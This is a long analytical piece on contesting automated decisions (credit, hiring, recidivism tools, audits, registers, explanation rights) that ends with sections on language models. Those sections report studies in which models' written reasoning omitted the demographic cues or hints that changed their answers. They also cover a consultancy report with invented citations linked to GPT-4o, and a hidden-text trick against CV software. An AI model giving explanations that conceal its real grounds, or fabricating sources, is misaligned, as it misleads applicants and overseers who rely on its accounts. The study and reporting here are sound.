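In a hypothetical example, a bank approves loans when the estimated probability of repayment is above 0.80, a threshold that makes sense if a default costs it four times what it earns from a repaid loan. It has 100 applicants with the same recorded features, of whom 82 would repay, so it approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a repayment rate of 0.90 and 50 with a rate of 0.74. The bank now rejects the second group, including 37 people who would have repaid, and lends to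 5 people in the first group who default, making 42 mistakes in total. If each default counts as four mistakes, the total falls from 72 to 57. The new evidence therefore helps the bank but leads to more wrong decisions, and all the additional ones are rejections of people who would have repaid.

Colin can still use his contract, but he will struggle to show how much difference it makes. The bank has no model that includes signed contracts, so nobody can calculate the second probability. Colin has to argue that the contract raises his chances by more than four percentage points, and a loan officer has to decide whether to believe him.

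### Does disagreement among models oblige the bank to approve?

Suppose Colin has no contract either. The bank trains nine more models on the same data, varying only choices that have no single right answer, such as the random numbers used to start the training. All ten models are equally accurate overall, but six approve Colin, while the one the bank uses rejects him. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity, and they call the set of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after a film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

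Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Colin has grounds for a challenge unless the bank has a good reason to prefer its own model. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) likewise points out that a decision is hard to justify on its merits if it depends on which of several equally defensible models the organisation happened to use. The framework turns the disagreement into a lower bound:

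P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about Colin) ≥ min(share approving, share rejecting)

Six of the ten models approve Colin and four reject him. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, the four are wrong, and if rejection is correct, the six are wrong. So at least 40% of the models are wrong (min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4). With only ten models, this bound is a rough estimate, and small samples tend to make it too low.

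The theorem doesn't identify which models are wrong, so a 40% error rate is a weaker reason to approve the loan than it sounds. If Colin's true probability of repaying is 0.79, the six favourable models are mistaken. The bound would also be 0.4 if the bank's model had approved him and six of the ten had rejected him, but few people would then want the bank to withdraw his loan.

Counting votes may not be the best way to combine the models. Suppose the six favourable models each give Colin 0.82, the bank's own gives 0.76 and the other three each give 0.68. Colin would win a majority vote, but his average of 0.772 is below the threshold.

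Before the bank can treat disagreement as a reason for approval, it needs a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) proposes one for prisons. The study examined RisCanvi, a tool that has helped prison staff in Catalonia assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. Singh and Castillo used records of more than 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. On average, two models agreed about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most of the disagreements were about people close to the threshold.

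Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", because prisoners get the benefit of a successful objection without having to make one. They tested the policy on people released in 2019 and compared it with the single models from which their search began. The share of people wrongly classed as reoffenders, among those who did not reoffend, fell from 43.0% to 27.8%. But the share of actual reoffenders whom the models missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%. (RisCanvi itself missed 84.3%.)

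Their argument depends on the decision being punitive. Criminal courts already have to resolve doubts in favour of the defendant, and a prisoner is harmed when somebody overestimates the risk. The argument is harder to apply to a loan, since the bank loses money if Colin defaults and he may end up with a debt he cannot pay. A bank that approved everyone whom at least one model favoured would also become more lenient with each model it added, because an extra model can only add approvals.

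The bank could also influence the result by choosing which models to compare. If it always trains the same kind of model with the same settings, it will find little disagreement between them. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models to be a random sample of the plausible, high-performing ones, chosen without regard to the applicant's features.

Disagreement between models seems most useful for deciding who should get a closer look. Colin's score is near the threshold and the models are split, so a loan officer has good reason to ask Colin whether he has relevant information that the form left out. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measures that could help with this, including "individual conflict ratios", which quantify how much models disagree about one person.

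### Who pays for the evidence

Correcting Colin's income takes little work. He sends a recent payslip, and the bank runs the model again. Training ten models takes more work, especially as each must meet the bank's standards for fairness and accountability, but the bank can use the same ten for every applicant. When an applicant offers evidence for overruling the output, such as a contract, letter or diagnosis, somebody has to read and judge each document individually.

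The framework assumes that Colin and the bank want the same thing, because the bank benefits from finding reliable borrowers. But if the bank expects to earn £400 from his loan and a careful review costs £500, it will lose money even if the review shows that he was right. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate. They also suggest that an organisation that can't support challenges properly should perhaps not automate the decision.

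Huang and Grote want applicants to be able to test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from a caseworker who understands the model, the subject and the law. This would help Yaojun, who might not realise that his diagnosis matters. The caseworker's salary would add to the cost of each dispute, and Huang and Grote do not say how much cost is reasonable. If nobody pays for such help, applicants who know some statistics or can afford a lawyer will have a considerable advantage.

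### When the challenger rejects the bank's standards

Like Maria with her career break, an applicant who thinks the bank's own principles are wrong gets little help from the framework. Some objections to the threshold can still be settled on the bank's terms. If the bank earns G from a repaid loan and loses L on a default, lending is profitable on average when

p > L / (L + G)

The threshold is 0.80 when the bank's loss, L, is four times its gain, G. If Colin could show that the loss is only twice the gain, the threshold should be about 0.67, and his 0.76 would be enough. This would change the bank's decision without questioning its aim of making a profit. An individual borrower is unlikely to have these figures, though a regulator might.

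Other objections have to be judged against a standard from outside the model. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Henin and Le Métayer do, that organisations should justify their decisions as well as explain them. A bank that refused a loan because of the applicant's age would need to show how its use of age follows from a permissible policy, such as requiring borrowers to finish repaying before they retire.

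Dignum and colleagues model a challenge as a turn-taking dialogue. The bank first asserts that it should reject the loan. The applicant denies this, so the bank must give a reason. She can then dispute the facts behind the reason or offer a stronger argument for the opposite conclusion. In one of their examples, the organisation refuses a youth loan because the applicant is over 18, and the applicant replies that she qualifies because she is under 25 and unemployed. If the rules contain that exception, her argument wins. The challenge ends when one side has no sufficiently strong argument left.

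This covers disputes that the loan framework leaves out. The organisation had applied the wrong rule, although the applicant's age was correct and no prediction about her needed to be wrong. Dignum and colleagues also allow arguments about values, such as "The decision is not fair".

Somebody still has to decide which arguments are stronger. Henin and Le Métayer's tool Algocate generates evidence for and against a decision, but according to Freiesleben and colleagues it needs a complete logical statement of the organisation's norms and a ranking of arguments by strength. Few organisations could write either. Dignum and colleagues let the context determine the ranking and accept that the parties may also argue about it.

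A legal rule can settle some of these arguments. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that an epistemically correct decision may still be unjust if past discrimination shaped the data. If people from Colin's neighbourhood have repaid less often because employers discriminated against them, 0.76 could be an accurate estimate and the bank's use of it still unlawful. Without such a rule, Colin's objection that banks should take more risks on people like him can succeed only if the bank accepts arguments about values. Dignum and colleagues say the institution would have to list the kinds of argument it allows before a computer could help settle challenges. They add that people should be able to contest the list too, but someone would have to rule on that challenge, and in an internal procedure it would probably be the bank.

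## What a challenger needs to be told

Colin can correct his income only if he finds out which figure the bank used. Joan can point to her missing page only if she learns that the software read one page, or at least that it found no certificate. Only the bank and the retailer have this information. Transparency should give it to the applicants, but the word covers four kinds of disclosure, which are easiest to tell apart by what each lets a person do.

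| Disclosure | What Joan might receive | What she can do with it | What she still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We used software to score your application" | Ask about the score and use any rights that apply to automated decisions | Tell whether the score was wrong |
| Reasons | "The software found no planning certificate" | Compare the reason with what she knows | Check how the software arrived at it |
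| Testable evidence | The text the software extracted, a log showing "Pages read: 1 of 2", scores of comparable applicants, or a rerun with a changed CV | Show that the score was wrong | Make anybody act on it |
| Public information | An entry in a register of AI systems, or an audit comparing men's and women's results | Learn which software the retailer uses and whether some groups do worse | Learn anything about her own score |

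Reasons help Joan more than they would help most people, because she knows she has the certificate. If the letter had given "insufficient planning experience" as the reason, she couldn't have told whether the software had misread her CV or had read it correctly and rated her harshly.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) sorts transparency by subject instead. "Outward" transparency covers a developer's motives, honest claims about what a system can do, and telling people when they are dealing with such a system. "Functional" transparency covers how the system works. One of Walmsley's examples is COMPAS, a program used in several US states to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, based on 137 standard questions. A defendant with a risk score of 80% could ask why he got that score, or how much weight the program generally gives to answers about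 family or education. Walmsley thinks outward transparency takes little more than honesty. Functional transparency is much harder to achieve with machine learning, because the system derives its rules from data and even its developers may no longer understand how it works.

### Does disclosure produce accountability?

The case for relying on disclosure goes roughly like this.

1. The organisation discloses accurate information about its outputs.
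2. Someone who cares about mistakes can find them in that information.
3. That person can make the organisation answer for them.
4. The organisation therefore corrects its mistakes, or takes more care to avoid them.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford gave the best-known critique of this reasoning in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that people can look inside a system without understanding it, that an organisation can hide important facts among many unimportant ones, and that information achieves little if its recipients have no power to act on it.

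Walmsley doubts the first premise. He argues that a complete account of a machine-learning system may be impossible, and that insisting on one may defeat the purpose of using the system, since organisations turn to machine learning partly because they don't know in advance which factors matter. He adds that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either, so the demand may hold machines to an unrealistic standard. These are good objections to demanding a complete account of a model, but Joan needs much less. The retailer can tell her how many pages the software read without knowing why it weighs certificates as it does.

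The second premise fails if Joan has to find one line in a log of ten thousand. But a union, a regulator or the kind of caseworker that Huang and Grote propose could read the log for her, if somebody paid for the work.

The third premise seems the weakest, because Joan could hold conclusive proof and still have nobody to send it to. Publicity sometimes works where no formal procedure exists, but a local newspaper is unlikely to cover one rejected application for a warehouse job.

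Walmsley's own suggestion is that where functional transparency is out of reach, organisations should make outputs contestable instead. He describes three ways to do this. A human decision maker can treat the output as one piece of evidence and hear the other side before deciding. Developers can ask users whether the results seem accurate and fair. A system can also learn from challenges, much as a music service learns from the songs its listeners dislike. He admits that this last idea is harder to apply in court, because defendants will always want lower risk scores. Other signals could replace their complaints, such as how often parole boards override the program or whether borrowers repay loans despite a poor prediction. (The bank would learn little from repayments about people like Colin, because it never lends to them.)

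Walmsley is right that nobody has to know how a system works to challenge its result. Joan can challenge her score without seeing the software's weights, but she needs to know that the software exists and to have some fact that makes her score look wrong. Contestability can therefore replace an account of the model's inner workings, but it can't replace notice or evidence. Walmsley points out that discrimination against a group is easier to detect than discrimination against one person, because an organisation can usually find a plausible excuse for a single decision. A defendant who had only their own COMPAS score could not have detected a pattern of this kind, but journalists at ProPublica compared scores across many defendants and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk.

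### Secrecy, gaming and privacy

The company that owns COMPAS treats its calculations as trade secrets. A provider has a real interest in keeping its model from competitors. But it has a much weaker case for refusing to show Joan the text its software extracted from her CV, or the score it gave her, because neither would help a competitor copy the product.

Disclosure can also help people cheat. Walmsley's example is an applicant who learns that CV software favours certain universities and adds "Oxford" or "Cambridge" in white text, which the software reads but a person doesn't see. The danger depends on what the organisation discloses and when. Publishing the software's preferences before the deadline invites such tricks, while telling Joan after the decision what the software read in her file gives her almost nothing to exploit. Publishing criteria can also give the retailer better applicants,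 for example if people learn that the job requires a planning certificate and get one.

Fraud detection is a harder case, because fraudsters could use the same information to avoid being caught. For these systems, Stewart would give access to licensed representatives, who would examine the system for the person affected and pass on only a summary.

Showing Joan comparable cases creates a privacy problem, because she would learn something about the other applicants. Removing names may not protect them if only a few people in the area do this kind of work. Averages are safer, and rerunning Joan's own file needs nobody else's data. But collecting less personal data can make discrimination harder to find. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that if an employer hasn't recorded its applicants' demographics, an auditor may need synthetic data to get statistically significant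 results.

### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* investigates how much evidence matters in real disputes. Disclosure can repair only two of the five breaks in his contestation pipeline. Notice and reasons help a person who doesn't know why the decision went against her, and testable evidence helps one who has an explanation but cannot check it. The other three breaks are a missing forum, missing standards and a missing remedy. Repairing these requires institutions more than disclosure, although an organisation can help by publishing the criteria its reviewers use.

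Stewart collected 168 cases from 19 countries, dating from 2012 to 2025. They concerned employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. He counted access to evidence as full if the claimants obtained the system's inputs and outputs and either its logic or comparable cases. Access was partial if they had outputs, or could infer a pattern from aggregate data, but had no inputs or logic. He counted a case as successful if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, an injunction or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

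| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Of the resolved cases, 101 of 109 succeeded with access to evidence (93%), and 1 of 11 succeeded without it (9%).

In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup* (2023), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law won a $365,000 settlement from a company whose software filtered out applicants over 55. By Stewart's account, the agency succeeded because it could compare results across applicants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a COMPAS score in sentencing, although Loomis could not find out how the program had weighted its inputs or compare his treatment with that of similar defendants. The one challenge that succeeded without evidence did so through political pressure. California's unemployment agency had locked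 large numbers of people out of their accounts. It reversed the lockouts in 2021 after a public outcry.

Claimants with access to evidence won about as often whether the organisation had given them a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. All four claimants who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost, though four cases are too few to prove much.

Six cases failed despite full access to the evidence, all of them against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, although the Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on other grounds.

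The 93% and 9% figures warrant a lot of caution. The study is a preprint, and Stewart coded every case himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he agreed with his earlier judgment about access in 47, which shows that he was consistent but not that anyone else would have agreed. His counts also vary between tables, one of which lists 13 resolved cases without evidence instead of 11. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system. His measure of access therefore partly reflects the quality of the claim, which makes the link between access and success less surprising.

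Selection is a bigger problem, because lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and strong claims may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The same results could appear even if evidence had no effect. Suppose 102 of the 120 resolved claims were strong enough to win with or without evidence, and the other 18 were bound to lose. If 101 of the strong claimants and 8 of the weak ones obtained evidence, the success rates would be exactly the ones Stewart found. Resources may matter too. All 34 resolved cases with a government agency behind them had evidence, while 9 of the 13 without evidence came from people who represented themselves or had only private lawyers.

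The unresolved cases could also narrow the gap. If every unresolved case without evidence succeeded and every one with evidence failed, the success rates would be 64% and 72% respectively.

Stewart makes no causal claim and expects that selection explains much of the pattern. He argues instead that, in fairness, a weak claim should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the claimant couldn't get evidence. This argument would be equally strong if the figure were 40% instead of 9%.

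### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes that people should be able to run changed versions of their own data through the system that made a decision about them. He calls this counterfactual interrogation. It differs from the counterfactual explanations discussed earlier because the person affected chooses what to change, rather than the organisation.

Anyone who received an unfavourable decision in which an algorithm played a material part would have 30 days to ask for access. They could then submit up to 50 variations and would see the score, a confidence interval and their rank for each, but nothing about the model's internals. The organisation would have to run the tests on the version of the model used in the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would be in the challenger's favour.

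Joan could submit a one-page version of her CV and see her score rise from 54 to 71. In Stewart's own example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and changing her name from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon raises it to 0.58. Replacing two older software technologies on her CV with two newer ones raises it to 0.69.

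The graduation year is strong evidence that the software penalises age. The technologies are weaker evidence, because the newer ones are different skills that an employer may have good reason to prefer. Stewart accepts that the parties will often disagree about which changes should make no difference. He would make the employer justify the difference and let an adjudicator decide.

A person would have grounds for appeal in any of four situations:

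- a change reverses the decision;
- a change moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points;
- she is close to the threshold and a change moves her rank by more than 5 points;
- at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination.

These triggers may be too sensitive. Based on informal testing, Stewart thinks meaningless changes typically move a score by 2 to 5 percentile points, so a shift of just over 5 points could be little more than noise. He estimates that 8% of changes would trigger a review if the limit were 20 points, which is higher than the 15 he proposes. If the results are independent, someone who tries ten changes would have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of triggering at least one review. Most people who tested the system properly would have grounds for appeal, including many whom it had treated correctly.

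Stewart expects the costs to be modest. He estimates that the testing equipment would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. Americans file about 8 million disputes a year over their credit records, equal to about 4% of the 200 million people who have them, and each dispute costs $5 to $10 to handle. If 4% of the retailer's 400 applicants tested their scores, handling the 16 tests would cost $80 to $160 at the same rate. But $10 would not pay a reviewer to spend an hour on Joan's CV, and if more than half of the tests led to appeals, most of the expense would come from reviewing the appeals.

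*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that needs so little computing that an employer could run it on every applicant. It scores each person twice, the second time with protected characteristics such as race and sex set to those of the advantaged group, and flags any decision that changes. On a standard set of US census records, reviewing 5% of the decisions found 55% of the people whom the model had harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers selected people by group. Barach defines harm by the same test that produces the flags, so these figures show that the method prioritises decisions for review well, but not that the flagged decisions were wrong by an independent standard. The method would also miss Joan's case, because the layout of a CV is not a protected characteristic.

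Joan might also miss the fault, because she would probably test her age and name long before she thought of the page count. Stewart acknowledges that useful tests are hard to choose, and that in the US trained testers, not people looking for a home, run similar tests for housing discrimination. He wants regulators to specify a standard set of 10 to 15 tests, and public money to pay for expert help.

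Applicants could use the tests to learn how to cheat, but one applicant's 50 attempts reveal little about a system with dozens of inputs. A hundred applicants working together would have 5,000 attempts, so Stewart would also check for coordinated patterns. The organisation could cheat too, by making the test version behave better than the real one, as in emissions-testing fraud. Stewart would have regulators run unannounced tests with unusual changes and penalise any difference in treatment.

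### New York City's bias audits

Testing rights remain a proposal, but New York City has tried compulsory publication. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

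The central figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the retailer's software passed 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

The early results were poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used a tool that it covers. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define the tools it covered or auditor independence, so auditors, vendors and employers had to settle what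 it meant in practice.

Even the published audits were hard to find. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) searched for every audit released up to early November 2024 and found 116. Two audits may not be comparable because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules do not say whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

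In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reported that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that published nothing was therefore less likely to attract attention than one that published a flawed audit. RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the department had found one.

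Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes how, by November 2026, the department had a new commissioner, a larger budget and a more aggressive approach. The law firm was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacted them. Somebody would have to repeat the 2024 count to find out whether more employers now publish.

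Publishing more audits would not oblige anyone to fix a biased tool, because, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes, the law imposes no duties when an audit finds a disparity. Employers may still face consequences under other laws. New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise explicitly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that this makes it riskier to keep using a tool whose data shows a disparity. An applicant's lawyer could use a published audit as evidence, which gives employers a reason to avoid publishing one.

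Even a perfect audit would not help Joan. If the software skipped the second page of every CV, it might well pass men and women at the same rate and have an impact ratio of 1.

### Registers of government systems

Many governments also list the AI systems they use. New York City publishes such a list every year, but it relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The city said its March 2026 report documented a record number of tools, which could mean that agencies are using more AI or only that they are reporting it more fully.

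*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a complete list may not help the people affected. It proposes four questions to ask of any rule or policy: who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the harm. A policy that covers only the first two has "procedural visibility", because the state learns from it about its own systems. It has "public contestability" only if it lets the people affected find out that AI played a part, dispute the result and have mistakes corrected.

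The main case study is North Carolina, where Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and read the state's policies alongside reports from 18 other states. The state requires its agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems and to notify people the systems may affect. But by its own terms, the policy that imposes the duty to notify creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to tell a benefits claimant about its AI system, it breaks an internal rule that she cannot enforce. The state's AI plan of July 2026 recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 and disclosure in benefits decisions by March 2027, but both recommendations are advisory.

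The claimant already has a general right to a county hearing, a state hearing and review by a court, and she can inspect her case file on appeal. But if she doesn't know that software was involved, she has little reason to ask what it did. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept human oversight and appeals but dropped notice and the opt-out, so people can appeal against AI-assisted decisions but may not know that AI was involved.

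Gaikwad and colleagues found practical reasons why inventories come first. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, but an enforceable right usually needs legislation, staff and agreement on difficult definitions. They also raise the possibility of "legitimacy before protection", in which legislators and the public see a published register and come to believe that the government has AI under control before anybody can challenge a decision. They present this as a risk to test and don't claim it has happened. They interviewed officials and advisers but no residents, so the interviews can't show how residents experience these systems.

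A fairly small change could make registers more useful to challengers. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest that each entry list the groups affected and the route for appeals, and that complaints carry the same identifier as the system. If the claimant's decision letter also carried that identifier, she could look up the system and find where to object. Staff could also see when many complaints concerned the same system.

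## Contesting text written by language models

Suppose the retailer replaces its scoring software with a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The recruiter gives it the job description and Joan's CV and asks for a short assessment. The program that converts CVs to plain text drops page two again, and the model writes: "Joan has solid warehouse experience but no formal planning qualification, and she may find a fast-paced environment challenging. Not recommended for interview."

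This is better for Joan than a score of 54 in one respect, because the assessment contains a specific false statement that she can disprove with her certificate. The rest of the assessment gives her much less basis for a challenge.

### Why a paragraph is harder to contest than a score

The written assessment has no threshold. When Joan had a score, she could settle the dispute by showing that the corrected figure of 71 was above the threshold of 60. Now the retailer can accept that she has the certificate and still reject her because she "may find a fast-paced environment challenging". Nobody can work out how much the missing certificate mattered, and no fact about Joan could show that the remark about a fast-paced environment is false, because it is consistent with her doing the job well or badly.

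The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. A language model usually picks at random among the likely next words, and one early choice influences everything that follows. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. Suppose the model recommends an interview in seven out of ten runs on Joan's full CV. If she gets a rerun and it recommends an interview, the retailer can reply that another run might not have. This is similar to the case of Colin's ten models, except that the conflicting answers come from a single model.

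The retailer could reduce the problem by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model picks the most likely word each time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in hiring by language models, used this setting and found little variation between repeated runs. This helps a challenger, because if the answer changes when a CV is edited, the edit is probably the cause. But a stable answer can be wrong every time, and the provider may have replaced the model by the time Joan appeals. A legal article on Mondaq similarly says, about compliance, that an organisation will struggle to explain an output to somebody who wants to correct or appeal against it if the organisation cannot easily reproduce the output or attribute it to a cause.

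It can also be hard to tell what a claim is based on. The remark about fast-paced environments might come from a gap in Joan's CV, a phrase in her covering letter or a pattern in the model's training text that has nothing to do with her. Unless the retailer makes the model cite a line of the CV for each claim, Joan does not know what to dispute. Even then, somebody has to check that the cited line exists.

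Errors in generated text are also easy to miss. A score of 540 out of 100 would look odd, but a false sentence about Joan's qualifications has the same grammar and confident tone as a true one, so nothing in it alerts a busy recruiter. People also tend to accept automated outputs without enough checking.

Finally, people copy text. The recruiter pastes "no formal planning qualification" into Joan's file. Six months later Joan applies for another job at the retailer, and a different recruiter assumes a colleague had established this. Nothing in the file shows that software wrote it, so Joan cannot learn that an AI output affected the second decision, and the first of the five steps fails. Correcting the original assessment would also leave the copy unchanged.

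### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on the system it uses to penalise welfare recipients automatically. The consultancy Deloitte had written the report for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by another professor there. He had never heard of the book, its title was outside her field, and it turned out not to exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors, including other invented works and a made-up quotation from a federal court judge, and alerted the press.

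Deloitte then reviewed the report and confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. In October the department published a corrected version, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed for the first time that the team had used a language model, GPT-4o. Deloitte did not confirm that the model had produced the errors, although language models are known to invent references.

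The false references got past Deloitte and the department because they looked like real ones. Rudge caught the first because he happened to know the supposed author's work. A welfare recipient facing a penalty would have had little chance of spotting them and no reason to suspect that a language model was involved.

The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed, which may be right but is hard to check. Rudge observed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on a particular source. An organisation can fix a score that is wrong because of a bad input by correcting the input and recalculating, but replacing a false reference in a report doesn't show where the claim came from or whether anybody had good grounds for it.

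### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can at least supply reasons on request. The retailer could prompt the model to explain each recommendation before giving it, and send Joan the explanation. The explanation would be useful evidence if its reasons were the ones that produced the recommendation.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models for bias in hiring. They gave the models real CVs, changing only signals of race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In simple tests, the instruction kept interview rates nearly equal across groups. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage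 points appeared. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of race or gender, using both keywords and GPT-4o, and found none. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which is trained to reason in writing before it answers. In one setting, it chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision flipped on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not acknowledge the signal in any of those 63 cases.

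Finding no such acknowledgements in 63 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so it is safer to conclude that they are rare than that they never happen. The experiment also simplified hiring, since most prompts had no detailed job description and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders. But its main comparison is hard to dismiss. If changing the name changes the decision, an explanation that discusses only experience and skills omits a factor that affected the decision.

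Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. When the prompt included one company's details, three leading models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap if they had to reason first. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested its prompt before adding that instruction could have concluded that written reasoning had eliminated the gap.

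A model's written reasoning may be especially unfaithful in hiring. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning could be more faithful on tasks a model cannot do without working through the steps, whereas almost any CV offers plausible grounds for a yes or a no. Evidence from exam-style questions is a little more favourable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but an organisation would need to test that on its own task.

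An unfaithful reason can still help Joan. "No formal planning qualification" is false whether or not it caused the recommendation, and the retailer should not rely on an assessment that gets a required qualification wrong. But correcting the stated reason may leave the recommendation unchanged, and a true stated reason doesn't rule out a hidden one. To find a hidden reason, somebody has to compare versions of the same CV, as in the tests Stewart wants applicants to be able to run. Even that could mislead an individual, because if the gap between groups is 10 percentage points, as many as nine in ten applicants could change the name on their own CV and see no difference.

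Fixing such a bias requires control over the system. Karvonen and Marks worked with four models whose internals they could change. For each group, they averaged the numbers a model computes while reading text about that group. The difference between two groups' averages gave them a direction that represents race or gender inside the model. They then shifted the model's calculations to the midpoint along that direction while it read each CV. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A retailer that rents a commercial model cannot do this, because only the provider has access to the internals.

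### The Dutch draft on explanations

The Dutch data protection authority has taken a strict position on such systems. In April 2026 it published draft guidance on the right to an explanation of solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation the authority expects. The organisation should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, of the kinds of data it uses and how much weight they carry. On request, it should also give a specific explanation that includes the person's own data, the weight of each factor in their case, any intermediate scores, and how the data led to the decision.

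A bank with a simple points system can tell an applicant what would have changed its decision. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the DPA's draft mentions a Finnish man who asked why he had been refused a loan and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. Karvonen and Marks found that language models' decisions can depend on personal characteristics in the same way, but they had to run their own experiment to find this because none of the explanations they checked mentioned it.

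For opaque models, the authority knows of no technique that explains a decision well enough. An organisation must therefore determine before deployment whether it can meet its duties. The draft also rules out asking a language model to explain itself. In its example, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. The explanation is a good reason to believe the answer, but it contains no information about how the model arrived at it.

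According to Mondaq's article, the draft suggests that an organisation using an opaque language model may find it practically impossible to comply. The article adds that the laws generally don't require a perfect reconstruction, and that an organisation can still describe the data it used, its policies, the model version, how it validated the model and what human review is available. Only the data would be useful to Joan, because the text the model received would show that page two was missing. The authority took comments until 26 May and, according to its workshop notice for the CPDP conference, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, planned to publish the guidance later in the year.

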